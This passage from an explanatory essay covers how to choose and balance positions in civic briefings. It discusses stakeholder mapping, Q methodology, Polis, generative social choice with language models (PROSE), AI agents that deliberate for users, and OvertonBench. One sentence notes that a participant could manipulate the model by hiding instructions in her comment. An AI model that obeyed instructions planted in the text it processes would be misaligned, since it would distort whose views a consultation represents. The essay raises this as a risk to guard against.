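The model mainly describes whom managers notice, so it is a poor rule for deciding whom voters should hear. Some scholars go further and argue that whether a group's claim is appropriate may matter far less than whether the group can affect the firm. This makes sense for a manager trying to predict trouble, but an adviser who followed it would give more weight in her briefing to groups that already have influence, much as journalists do when they take their range of opinion from officials.

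A common alternative is a grid that plots stakeholders' interest against their influence. It divides them into "key players" with a lot of both, "context setters" with influence but little interest, "subjects" with interest but little influence, and a "crowd" with little of either. Disabled residents would be subjects. Reed and colleagues warn that such methods tend to find the "usual suspects", and that analysts often use them without consulting the stakeholders, so the results may reflect the analysts' biases.

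An adviser could use the salience model in reverse, to find groups that need extra help to be heard. Disabled residents would then come first because they have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. This approach is close to the test of who would bear the consequences.

Future residents are harder to include because nobody can interview them. Reed and colleagues allow future generations, and even non-human entities, to count as stakeholders, but somebody has to speak for them. A developer might say future residents will want parking, while a climate group might say they will want streets without cars. An adviser who lists future residents as stakeholders still has to work out which position to add.

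### Why a list of groups is not a list of positions

People in the same group can want different things, and people in different groups can want the same thing. Suppose the adviser interviews ten people from each of three groups:

| Group | Keep access | Charge drivers | Close, with exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop owners | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Commuters | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Disabled residents | 5 | 1 | 4 |

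If she invites one spokesperson per group to present its most common view, all three will argue for keeping access. The event will look balanced because each group gets equal time, but nobody will present the positions of the other 13 people she interviewed.

Seven people, some of them shop owners and the others disabled residents, want closure with exemptions. These shop owners might run cafés and want tables in the street, while these disabled residents might want pavements free of parked cars. If she organised the slate by group, she could print this position twice or miss it altogether.

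She could split the groups further, for example by separating cafés from other shops, but it isn't obvious where to stop. In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) see this problem in attempts to give women or ethnic minorities their own representatives, since no single account of a group's interests captures everything its members think. They propose finding the viewpoints first, then people who hold them.

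### Q methodology

Researchers using Q methodology find viewpoints by comparing how people rank the same statements. They first collect several hundred statements about an issue from discussion groups, letters to newspapers, radio phone-ins, speeches and blogs. They then cut these to between 35 and 60, using categories to keep the selection varied. For example, Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest choosing some statements about who can act, some about people's motives, and some that use metaphors.

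Each participant then sorts the statements into columns from "most agree" to "most disagree". Researchers often fix the number of statements in each column, so participants can't strongly agree with everything. In Polis, people instead vote on statements one at a time.

The researchers then calculate how closely each pair of participants agrees. Suppose participants score five statements +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, using each score once. If *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the scores that two people give to statement *i*, the correlation between their rankings is

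*r* = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* / Σ *xᵢ*²

The denominator is always 10 in this example. Three residents sort the statements as follows:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children should be able to cross the road safely | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Buses must improve before anything else changes | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| A charge only stops people who can't afford it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shops fail when customers can't park | −1 | −2 | +2 |
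| The council just wants the money | −2 | −1 | +1 |

Ana and Ben have a correlation of 0.8, so they see the issue in much the same way. Each has a correlation of −0.9 with Carl.

With dozens of participants, researchers use factor analysis to reduce these correlations to a few typical rankings. A participant's correlation with a typical ranking is called a loading. For each typical ranking, the researchers look at the statements near the top and bottom, then briefly describe the viewpoint and name it.

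In one application, Dryzek and Leslie Holmes studied political opinion in Russia in the late 1990s and found three viewpoints. People who held the first, "chastened democracy", remained committed to democracy despite the country's political disasters. Those who held the second, "reactionary antiliberalism", regretted the end of the Soviet Union and opposed what had followed. Those who held the third, "authoritarian development", rejected both the Soviet past and the present, and hoped for a better economy under a disciplined autocracy.

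A public relations manager who called herself a liberal had the highest loading on chastened democracy, at 70 out of 100. A teacher who called himself a Russian nationalist had the highest loading on reactionary antiliberalism, at 59. A student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics shared the highest loading on authoritarian development, at 60. An adviser who sorted people by occupation or political interest would have had little reason to group those two.

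These people still had views of their own. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common, so a loading of 70 (a correlation of 0.70) means the manager's ranking shared only 49% of its variation with the typical one. The teacher's ranking shared about 35%.

The researchers also chose the names, and few people would probably call themselves reactionary antiliberals. An adviser who used such a label in a briefing could prejudice readers before they reached the argument. She could avoid this by asking the people with the highest loadings to suggest or approve the name.

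Q methodology can find only viewpoints that the participants hold and the statements allow them to express. If no statement mentions letting each district decide, people who care about that can't show it in their rankings. The method also doesn't measure how common a viewpoint is, because researchers often recruit a small, deliberately varied group.

An adviser also has to turn viewpoints into positions. Ana and Ben largely agree about what matters, but Ana might want closure and Ben might want better buses first. The adviser could ask people with high loadings on each viewpoint which policy they prefer, and list the different answers. Sometimes a viewpoint leads more directly to a policy. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's example, explaining crime by criminals' psychology leads to retribution, by rational choice to deterrence, by social causes to social policy, and by offenders' isolation from society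 to restorative justice.

### Representing discourses instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer think democracies should sometimes choose representatives for discourses. They define a discourse as a shared way of understanding an issue, including what exists, who can act and why. They imagine a "Chamber of Discourses" in which each relevant discourse has at least one articulate representative, however many people share it. It might even be useful to represent a discourse that nobody holds, much as the Catholic Church once had a devil's advocate argue against candidates for sainthood.

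To set up such a chamber, organisers could ask several hundred randomly selected people to sort statements, identify the discourses by factor analysis, and invite people with high loadings on each one. If the discourses are already well understood, a cheaper opinion survey might be enough. In-depth interviews suit issues that people don't yet have a clear way of talking about, and historical research can help when the relevant people are too scattered to interview.

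The main practical advantage of choosing people by viewpoint is that a small group can cover many viewpoints. If 5% of residents hold a viewpoint, a random group of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁵). Choosing by viewpoint avoids this problem for any viewpoint the researchers have found. It also gives rare viewpoints a larger share of the seats than they have of the population, so an adviser should use the chamber's discussions to find positions and arguments but shouldn't treat its votes as public opinion.

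A liberal might object that people should settle their own conflicting views before anyone represents them. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that requiring this can force people to suppress part of what they think. In their example, a government employee prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another to protect her job. An adviser can partly avoid the dispute by including both the moral case and the case about jobs, without deciding which is the voter's real view.

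Selection may also favour extremism, since most people draw on several discourses and those who fit one unusually well may not be typical. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest choosing such people to generate ideas and people with mixed views to reach verdicts, or giving each group its own chamber. They admit this is speculative, partly because people change their minds in discussion. In an environmental citizens' jury that Niemeyer studied, a discourse that tried to calm both sides' worries became clearly more favourable to preservation.

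The most serious objection is that nobody elects a person chosen for a loading of 70, so voters cannot remove them as they can a politician. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that their method could empower an unaccountable elite of social scientists. *Systemic Representation* raises a similar concern about all unelected representatives, who may mobilise their supporters through framing and manipulation.

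Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest several safeguards. Citizens could help choose the statements, the people who share a discourse could pick their own representative, and outsiders could comment on the final selection. Representatives who changed their minds would have to explain why in terms that made sense within the original discourse. These measures would make the process easier to challenge, but citizens would still depend on specialists to explain why the analysis produced three discourses rather than four.

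### Ulrich's boundary questions

The Swiss planning theorist Werner Ulrich argued in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983) that every plan depends on boundary judgements, which are decisions about what and whom to take into account. He devised twelve questions to make these judgements explicit, covering whose purposes a plan serves, who has power over it, whose knowledge counts, and what makes it legitimate for people it affects but does not involve.

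Each question has two versions, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. For example, the adviser can ask who decides which knowledge counts in the city's traffic plan, and who ought to. Perhaps only traffic engineers decide now, but people who use wheelchairs should too. She might also ask who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. If nobody speaks for the 4 a.m. cleaners and somebody should, she has found a gap.

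These questions go beyond ordinary stakeholder mapping because they also apply to the person drawing the map. Reed and colleagues describe a circular problem in which analysts must know the issue to identify the stakeholders, but must consult the stakeholders to define the issue fairly. In practice, the team in charge usually defines it. One remedy is to use early interviews and focus groups to revise the definition of the issue, then further interviews to revise the list of stakeholders, and to repeat as needed. The team could use Ulrich's questions to decide what to look for in each round.

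Ulrich also wanted ordinary citizens to use these questions to challenge experts. A resident of Canal Street doesn't need to understand traffic models to ask why the study stopped at the ring road. If the engineers answer that their data ended there, they have given a practical reason for the boundary, which others can now dispute.

The adviser could publish the answers as a list of the groups and positions she left out, along with who made each decision and why. Such a list still can't include a group she has never heard of. She can also answer all twelve questions in her own favour, although that is harder to do convincingly when critics can read her answers.

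### Using language models to make the map

A full mapping exercise takes many interviews, so an adviser might ask a language model to list the stakeholders instead. Ofsa and Topcu (2025) tested this approach in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, using a NASA student design challenge about a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. They drew up their own list of 12 stakeholders and compared it with 25 separate answers from ChatGPT-3.5.

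On average, the model identified 6.76 of the 12 expected stakeholders and missed 5.24, or about 44%. It also added 4.80 entries that were too specific for that stage, such as a particular NASA laboratory, and 0.20 that were wrong. The average answer therefore had 11.8 entries, so a reader couldn't tell from its length that nearly half the expected stakeholders were missing.

Asking the model again would help with only some of these omissions. It named the mission's crew in roughly half its answers, so if the answers were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of five included the crew. But the model never named the environment the crew would have to survive in, even though the prompt allowed environmental factors as stakeholders. It also consistently missed the US government, which pays for NASA.

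ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the researchers chose the 12 stakeholders using their own judgement, so 44% is a poor estimate of what a current model would miss on a traffic question. The difference between occasional and systematic omissions probably still matters. An adviser could look for systematic omissions by comparing the model's list with the stakeholders identified through snowball interviews.

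Models may be more reliable when they extract information from a text. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared model and human answers to a survey about government policies. The answers agreed in 84–95% of cases on policy instruments, target groups and themes. The models stayed close to the documents, while the human experts added context and implications for society. This approach suits summarising a council's plans, but a model that stays close to a plan is unlikely to identify a group the plan omits.

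*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) tested a system that extracts software requirements from conversations. For explicitly stated requirements, the system had 100% recall and 73% precision, so it missed none, but about a quarter of what it extracted was wrong. Some errors came from people ending a sentence with "right?", which the system treated as a request to automate something that was already automatic. A similar system might record "You're going to close the street, right?" as support for closure. Experts agreed only moderately on how useful the unstated requirements inferred by the tested system were.

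An adviser who will check the results can deal with false entries more easily than omissions, because she can compare each entry with the transcript. To find an omission, she would have to read the whole transcript.

Some researchers also ask models to speak for the stakeholders. In *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), a model generated stakeholders and judged the risks of AI systems from their viewpoints. Its judgements varied with the stakeholder, which suggests that giving a model roles can bring out disagreements that a single general answer would hide. This doesn't show that real people in those roles would disagree in the same way, and the paper warns that synthetic stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations.

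*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes how simulated stakeholders exchanged ideas about the risks of chatbot companions. It acknowledges leaving out vulnerable groups and important experts, such as mental health clinicians and social workers, and warns that simulated members of marginalised communities may be caricatures. It recommends simulation only for prompting human ideas before real people take part. Simulation can therefore miss the stakeholders that mapping is supposed to find, because somebody still chooses whom to simulate.

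Researchers can tie a model more closely to human opinion by matching it to real ratings. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) did this with 234 scenarios about the effects of AI, each rated by about six or seven lay people for severity, magnitude and plausibility. The model's ratings then replaced human ratings in a simulation too large for human raters. The model did not match any demographic group significantly better than another. But six or seven people are unlikely to include anyone from a small group with an unusual stake in a scenario, so this method seems better suited to estimating typical reactions than to finding neglected positions.

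### What the adviser still has to decide

Mapping is most useful for preventing accidental omissions. An adviser who asks a delivery driver whom else to see will hear about people that neither she nor her advisory group had thought of. If she also keeps a list of exclusions, critics can see which omissions were deliberate.

She still has to decide when to stop. Suppose she stops after ten interviews in a row produce no new position. If 5% of residents hold a position she hasn't heard, and she picks people at random, there is a 60% chance that all ten interviews will miss it (0.95¹⁰). With 60 interviews the chance falls to about 5%, but few advisers have time for that many. A snowball sample could do worse than a random one if people who hold the position rarely know the people she has already met.

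The map also doesn't determine how much space each position should get. In the earlier interviews, keeping access was the most common choice in all three groups, so it would get the whole page if each group presented only its main view. It would get a third if each position had equal space, and 57% if space were proportional to the number of interviewees who chose each position. The 57% depends on her decision to interview ten people from each group, although the city may have fifty times as many commuters as shop owners, so it may be less democratic than it seems.

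If the council has already decided that the question is how to charge drivers, even a perfect map of stakeholders will produce only options for charging and leave out people who want better buses first.

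## Choosing positions from what people themselves say

An adviser who maps stakeholders decides whom to interview and which answers to merge. She can hand over part of that work by letting residents write statements and using software to choose among them. Some systems choose by counting votes on these statements, while others use a language model to write new ones.

### How Polis groups people

The best-known voting system of this kind is Polis, which Taiwan's government used for its consultation on Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. In a typical conversation, a convener introduces the topic, writes opening statements, called seeds, and sends people a link. Participants vote on one statement at a time and can submit their own statements of up to 140 characters. Others see these either immediately or after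 the convener approves them.

The votes fill a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells stay empty because people leave early and new statements keep arriving. As Grossi explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), the software first fills the gaps with estimates. It then places people who voted alike close together on a map, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which votes differ most. Finally, k-means clustering divides the people on the map into groups. The results show which statements distinguish each group and which have support in every group.

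This resembles Q methodology, except that participants can add statements along the way. The OvertonBench benchmark uses the same kind of clustering to find viewpoints. The map is only a rough summary. Grossi points out that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no votes. Near-duplicate statements, or clones, can also distort the map. If there are ten versions of one complaint about parking, people's views on parking can affect their positions on the map through ten statements instead of one.

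### What the number of groups changes

Polis compares divisions into two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that separates participants best. A smoothing rule keeps that number from changing too often as votes come in. The developers set the upper limit at five, so if participants hold six distinct viewpoints, at least two of those viewpoints have to share a group.

Suppose 50 participants want to keep access to the city centre, 30 want a charge and 20 want closure. They vote on the statement "People who live in the centre should never pay to drive there." It gets support from 35 of the people who want to keep access, 27 of those who want a charge and 2 of those who want closure. With two groups, the software would probably put the supporters of the charge and closure together, because both want fewer cars. In that combined group, 29 of 50 people agree, so the statement has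 a majority in both groups and looks like common ground. If the same votes are sorted into three groups, the supporters of closure have their own group, where only 10% agree.

The groups also depend on the order of events, because Polis starts each map update from the previous result instead of recalculating everything. Gelauff found that, because of choices like this, nobody can reproduce the final groups from the exported votes alone. Yet reports and news coverage routinely lead with the number of groups, as if it were a fact about the public. Gelauff advises conveners to clean the data after a conversation closes and run their own analysis.

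Even a fresh analysis wouldn't reveal a single correct number of groups. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a public has no collective will independent of the procedure for finding it, only more or less reasonable representations. A convener could at least report which conclusions hold whether there are two, three, four or five groups. In the example, the exemption for residents would not hold in every case.

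### Treating every possible statement as a candidate

Polis can only choose among statements that somebody submitted. If 20 people want a charge but each attaches a different condition, there may be no statement that all 20 like. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Generative Social Choice* by treating every possible statement on a topic as a candidate.

Nobody can list every possible statement, so the method uses two kinds of query to a language model. Both involve a rating, *uᵢ*(*α*), of how well statement *α* represents person *i*. In a discriminative query, DISC(*i*, *α*), the model predicts this rating from what the person has already written. In a generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), the model is asked to write a statement that makes the *r*-th highest rating in group *S* as high as possible. In a group of ten, *r* = 10 means the statement has to suit the least satisfied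 person, so it may be bland, while *r* = 1 allows a statement that suits one person perfectly and that everyone else dislikes.

To produce five statements from 100 people, the program first requests a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. It predicts how each person would rate the statement and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

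GPT-4 was not good at the generative query because it tended to write bland statements for large groups and hardly responded to changes in *r*. The researchers therefore had it write several candidate statements for smaller groups, some made up of people with similar views, and used the predicted ratings to pick the best.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure represents people fairly if the model answers both queries perfectly. Their standard is called balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of statements and *W* the slate. The standard requires a matching *ω* that assigns each person to a statement on the slate, with about *n*/*k* people for each statement. There must then be no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* for which all three of these conditions hold:

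- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *uᵢ*(*α*) ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*
- *uᵢ*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members all rate the same possible statement at least *θ*, then at least one of them must be matched with a statement she rates at least *θ*.

The proof concerns the first member of such a group whom the program sets aside. Until then, the whole group was waiting, so the model could have written *α*, which at least *n*/*k* people rate *θ* or higher. A perfect model would write a statement that did at least as well by this measure, so she would get one she rates *θ* or higher.

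The matching has to be balanced because a slate could otherwise give everyone a statement they agree with and still be lopsided. Suppose two thirds of residents want a charge and one third want closure. A slate with one statement for the charge and two for closure would satisfy everyone, but most of it would go to the smaller group. Balanced matching rules this out because one of three statements can't stand for two thirds of the people.

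With five statements, the standard protects only groups of at least 20% who could agree on a statement. A position held by 15% might appear, but the standard doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The pilot on chatbot personalisation

In November 2023, the researchers asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to each user. Participants read background information, considered three scenarios, answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements written by GPT-4. The process turned their answers and ratings into five statements, each with a rule for chatbots, a reason and an example. The main concerns in the statements were privacy and data security, user control, and truthfulness.

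A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the best overall fit. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". The slate seems to have missed the views of some of the other seven. For example, three thought the benefits of using all available data could outweigh the risks to privacy.

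So the slate fitted most people, but this is weaker evidence that it covered the range of positions. Five statements on three concerns are bound to overlap, and many people will agree with almost any reasonable statement for privacy.

A later version of the paper is a harder test because it concerns abortion and includes a second slate for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated their assigned statements 5.31 on average for the main slate and 5.15 for the comparison slate, a small advantage. The largest group with a claim against the main slate had five members, who all gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. The standard requires 20 members, so the slate could leave this group out.

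This version also tested the model's predictions directly. GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time.

### A budget of words

Limiting a slate to five statements doesn't limit its length, and five may be too few or too many. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, instead sets a word budget and gives each person an equal share of it. If 100 residents share a 200-word briefing, each controls two words, so a 40-word statement needs the shares of 20 supporters.

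The program works as follows:

1. It starts with the highest level of agreement and the shortest permitted length.
2. It asks the model for statements up to that length, written for people who don't yet have one.
3. It predicts who would agree with each statement at that level, and picks the statement with the most supporters.
4. If the supporters control enough words, it adds the statement to the slate and sets aside as many people as are needed to pay for it, starting with those who agree most. If they don't, it allows a longer statement and tries again.
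5. When it runs out of lengths to try, it accepts a lower level of agreement and goes back to the shortest length.

The number of statements then depends on how people's views divide. A large group with a shared view can get one long statement or several short ones.

If the budget is *B* words and statement *α* is *c*(*α*) words long, a group now needs *c*(*α*) × *n*/*B* members, rounded up, to have a claim to that statement. Boehmer and colleagues call this version of the standard cBJR, where the "c" stands for cost.

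### When the model's answers are only approximate

No language model answers these queries perfectly, so Boehmer and colleagues allow for four kinds of error. Predicted ratings can be wrong by up to *β* levels. The statements the model writes can fall short in three ways. People may like them up to *δ* levels less than the target, they may attract only a fraction *γ* of the supporters that the best statement would, and the model may search only among statements up to a fraction *μ* of the allowed length. They added the last allowance because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit.

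The guarantee then weakens to

(2*β* + *δ*, 1/(*γμ*))-cBJR

The first number is how many levels of agreement a group might lose, and the second is how many times larger the group must be before it has any protection. The prediction error counts twice because it can make the program both underrate a good statement and overrate the one it picks.

Suppose *β* and *δ* are both 1, *γ* is 0.8 and *μ* is 0.5. The first number is then 3 and the second is 2.5, so a 40-word statement that needed 20 supporters out of 100 now needs 50. Even a group that large, whose members would all give a statement the top score of 6, might get only statements they score 3. This guarantee is poor, but no other method could guarantee a loss of fewer than 2*β* + *δ* levels, and the second number is also close to the best possible. In simulations with random errors, the program did much better than this worst case.

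Nobody knows the four error values for GPT-4o on a new topic. The program can run without them, but an organiser would need them to tell participants how strong the guarantee is.

### Tests of PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version, called PROSE, with GPT-4o. They tested it on three sets of reviews, each from 80 patients, with 160 words for each slate. Two sets were about birth control and one was about an obesity drug. A fourth test used comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with 164 words for the slate.

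They compared PROSE with four simpler methods. One was a version of PROSE that produced five statements of any length, which made its slates two to three times longer. Another grouped similar texts and wrote a statement for each group. The last two used a single prompt to get a whole slate from GPT-4o, one with the participants' texts and one without. The table shows how well people's assigned statements represented them, as an average score from 1 to 6. The figures in brackets are the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation of cBJR.

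| Method | Birth control, balanced ratings | Birth control, imbalanced ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Grouping similar texts | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
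| Single prompt without texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average and the fewest violations on every dataset. The difference in averages was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the obesity drug, where GPT-4o did almost as well without reading any reviews.

However, GPT-4o gave all of these scores, not patients or residents. It used a different and more expensive prompt from the one inside PROSE, which the researchers chose so that PROSE would not be evaluated with its own prompt. The two prompts' scores correlated only weakly. This makes the test more independent, but at least one of the prompts must be a poor guide to what people think. PROSE also left violations on all four datasets.

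Some evidence from real people suggests that slates of this general kind can work better than the Polis summary. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

### Nine people against one

Boehmer and colleagues use a small example to explain why the space an opinion gets should be proportional to its support. In their example, nine people hold opinion X and one holds the opposite. The budget is 100 words, so each person controls 10. A slate contains one 10-word statement for X and one of the same length against it, and each side is completely happy with its statement.

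This slate satisfies a weaker standard, called cost-justified representation, which doesn't require a balanced matching. Everyone has a statement they fully agree with, so no group has a claim to anything better. But someone who read only the slate could easily think opinion was evenly divided.

Under cBJR, a 10-word statement can represent only one of the ten people, so the two statements leave eight supporters of X unrepresented. To represent all nine, the slate has to use 90 words on X, which leaves 10 for the opposite view.

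Dividing the space in proportion to support suits a report on what people think. It is much less suitable for a briefing meant to help people decide whether X is true or wise. Nine supporters don't necessarily have nine different arguments, and 10 words is too few to give a reason, some evidence and a reply to the other side. The nine also know their own case already, so they would probably learn more from 50 words against X than from another 40 in favour. Revel and Pénigaud make a related distinction between a mirror, in which citizens can recognise themselves, and a process that prompts them to reflect on their aims among conflicting values. Proportional space works as a mirror, while equal space is usually the way to prompt reflection.

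Dividing space in proportion to population especially disadvantages small groups with a lot at stake. In a 1,000-word leaflet for a city of 120,000, the 60 residents of Canal Street would get half a word.

Equal space has problems too. If the supporters of X split into three slightly different positions, they get three of the four equal shares, whereas under a proportional rule they get 90 words however they divide them. Equal space can also weaken readers' sense of a consensus, as paired comments did in Koehler's experiments. An adviser with enough room could print a proportional account of what residents think, followed by a separate part with cases of equal length for the positions under debate. She would still need a test for which positions to include in the second part.

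### Where discretion remains

Both methods represent the people who take part, who may be quite unlike the public. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants, but they were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, discussing what the movement should stand for. Even an algorithm that divided the space carefully among them would give hardly any to conservatives.

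The question and the first statements also narrow what people say. Gelauff illustrates Polis with a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. A participant can submit "rabbits are undervalued", but the question doesn't invite it and the convener can reject it. If she submits it late, many people will have left before seeing it. Participants have access to less than half of the statements in a conversation, and they respond to more of them when the number left looks manageable. A convener who approves everything to be inclusive may therefore get fewer votes on each statement.

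Fish and colleagues required every statement to contain a rule, which may not suit someone who wants chatbots to have no rules. They also showed participants example statements from GPT-4. For Bowling Green, Boehmer and colleagues hand-picked the 41 people so that their suggestions would overlap. These choices are sensible in an experiment, but a city that made them in a real consultation would be influencing which positions ended up on the slate.

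Somebody also has to set the number of statements or words. Going from five statements to ten lowers the minimum size of a protected group from 20% to 10%. A limit on total words leaves the number of positions open, but it still determines how large a group must be to be guaranteed a sentence.

Using one language model both to write statements and to predict support for them is a newer kind of discretion, and harder to see. If GPT-4o underestimates how many residents would accept tradable permits, it may write no statement about them, or predict too little support for one it does write. Having the same model check the slate could repeat the mistake. Boehmer and colleagues warn about such bias and about manipulation, for instance by a participant who hides instructions to the model in her comment.

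Fish and colleagues suggest a good safeguard. Participants would vote on the finished slate and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no large group that it had ignored. This relies on people's votes instead of the model's predictions, although it can't reveal a position that nobody wrote down.

### Whether new positions can enter

In theory, generative social choice can select a position that nobody has proposed, because every possible statement is a candidate. This is most plausible when the new position is a compromise. Suppose some residents write that a charge would hurt people on low incomes, and others write that the buses are too slow. A model could propose a charge that exempts people on low incomes and pays for faster buses, and the residents' comments would give it some basis for predicting who would agree.

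A model has much less basis for predicting whether people would support an unfamiliar idea. A resident who has never heard of tradable permits has probably written nothing that shows whether she would like them. PROSE also writes its statements as a consensus for people with similar views, which favours summaries of what they have already said. Boehmer and colleagues would eventually like to use their method to propose new city projects that appeal to voters and fit a budget, but they think this was beyond GPT-4o. Better models may manage it, though they would still have to predict people's opinions of ideas they have never considered.

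Polis includes any idea that one participant proposes and the convener approves. The idea must then win votes as a statement of at most 140 characters, which is hard for a scheme as complicated as tradable permits. An organiser would learn more about such ideas by polling a random sample of people who have read a fuller explanation than by using either method.

### AI agents that speak for participants

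Most people don't have time to write statements and vote on every issue, so researchers have recently tried giving each person an AI agent that takes part for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then joins discussions while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed group statements. It can also write a new statement if it judges that an important position is missing, so the list of statements can grow without anybody being present.

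The Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise comparisons, then picks a single winner. The platform puts each new statement in the middle of every agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders. During that time, even a near-copy of the leading statement sits in the middle, so the rule's usual protection against clones doesn't apply.

The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were also suspiciously alike. Their similarity averaged 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may have been unusual.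 Still, the pattern suggests that agents fill gaps in their notes with whatever the underlying model tends to say, which would remove rare positions before any vote.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency towards agreement in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They ran 1,000 discussions in which agents spoke for simulated people and drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers had to make agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities to get real disagreement.

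They then measured each agent's influence in 5,947 budget discussions, by how close the final budget came to the one its simulated person wanted. If *pⱼ* and *gⱼ* are the percentages that the person and the group give to priority *j*, the similarity is

100 − ½ Σ |*pⱼ* − *gⱼ*|

For example, someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 has a similarity of 80 with a group that gives 25 to each. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less.

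None of these advantages depends on how many people hold a position or how good the case for it is. An organiser could remove several of them by using one model for everyone, limiting message length and changing the speaking order. It would be harder to stop people telling their agents to be stubborn.

Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They could join the discussion themselves, have an agent speak for them, or give their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred an agent to the single AI system. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between that system and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The other voices in all three versions came from AI personas, so we can't tell from the study whether people would be as content to send an agent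 to a discussion with their actual neighbours.

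## Measuring whether an answer is balanced

An adviser can draw up a good list of positions and still write an answer that leaves half of them out. Researchers have recently proposed two ways to check a finished answer by asking people who disagree with each other to rate it. Coverage is the share of positions whose supporters feel the answer represents them. Equal approval depends on how much people on each side like the answer and how close their ratings are. Both scores require a list of sides, which the two main studies got in very different ways.

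### Coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test called OvertonBench. It starts from *W*(*x*), the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*. If *M*(*x*) is a model's answer, then

*coverage*(*M*, *x*) = (number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*) that *M*(*x*) represents) / |*W*(*x*)|

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A model that represented every viewpoint on every question would score 1.

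The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered 3 of 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Fifteen questions were political, and the rest covered subjects such as religion, family and work. Participants wrote a short answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten other participants' answers. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

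Poole-Dayan and colleagues derived the sides from participants' votes. They adapted the clustering method of Polis to sort people into groups, and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. An earlier version of the project had used three preset stances (liberal, conservative and neutral), which the lead researcher found too coarse. With the new method, the team found between 3 and 19 viewpoints on each political question.

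One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The participants formed six groups. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. OpenAI's o4-mini covered these two viewpoints and missed the other four, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. The other seven models covered none of the six. The researchers also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by its support, and o4-mini's was about 0.66. An answer that covered only the other four viewpoints would score 0.67 unweighted but only about 0.34 weighted.

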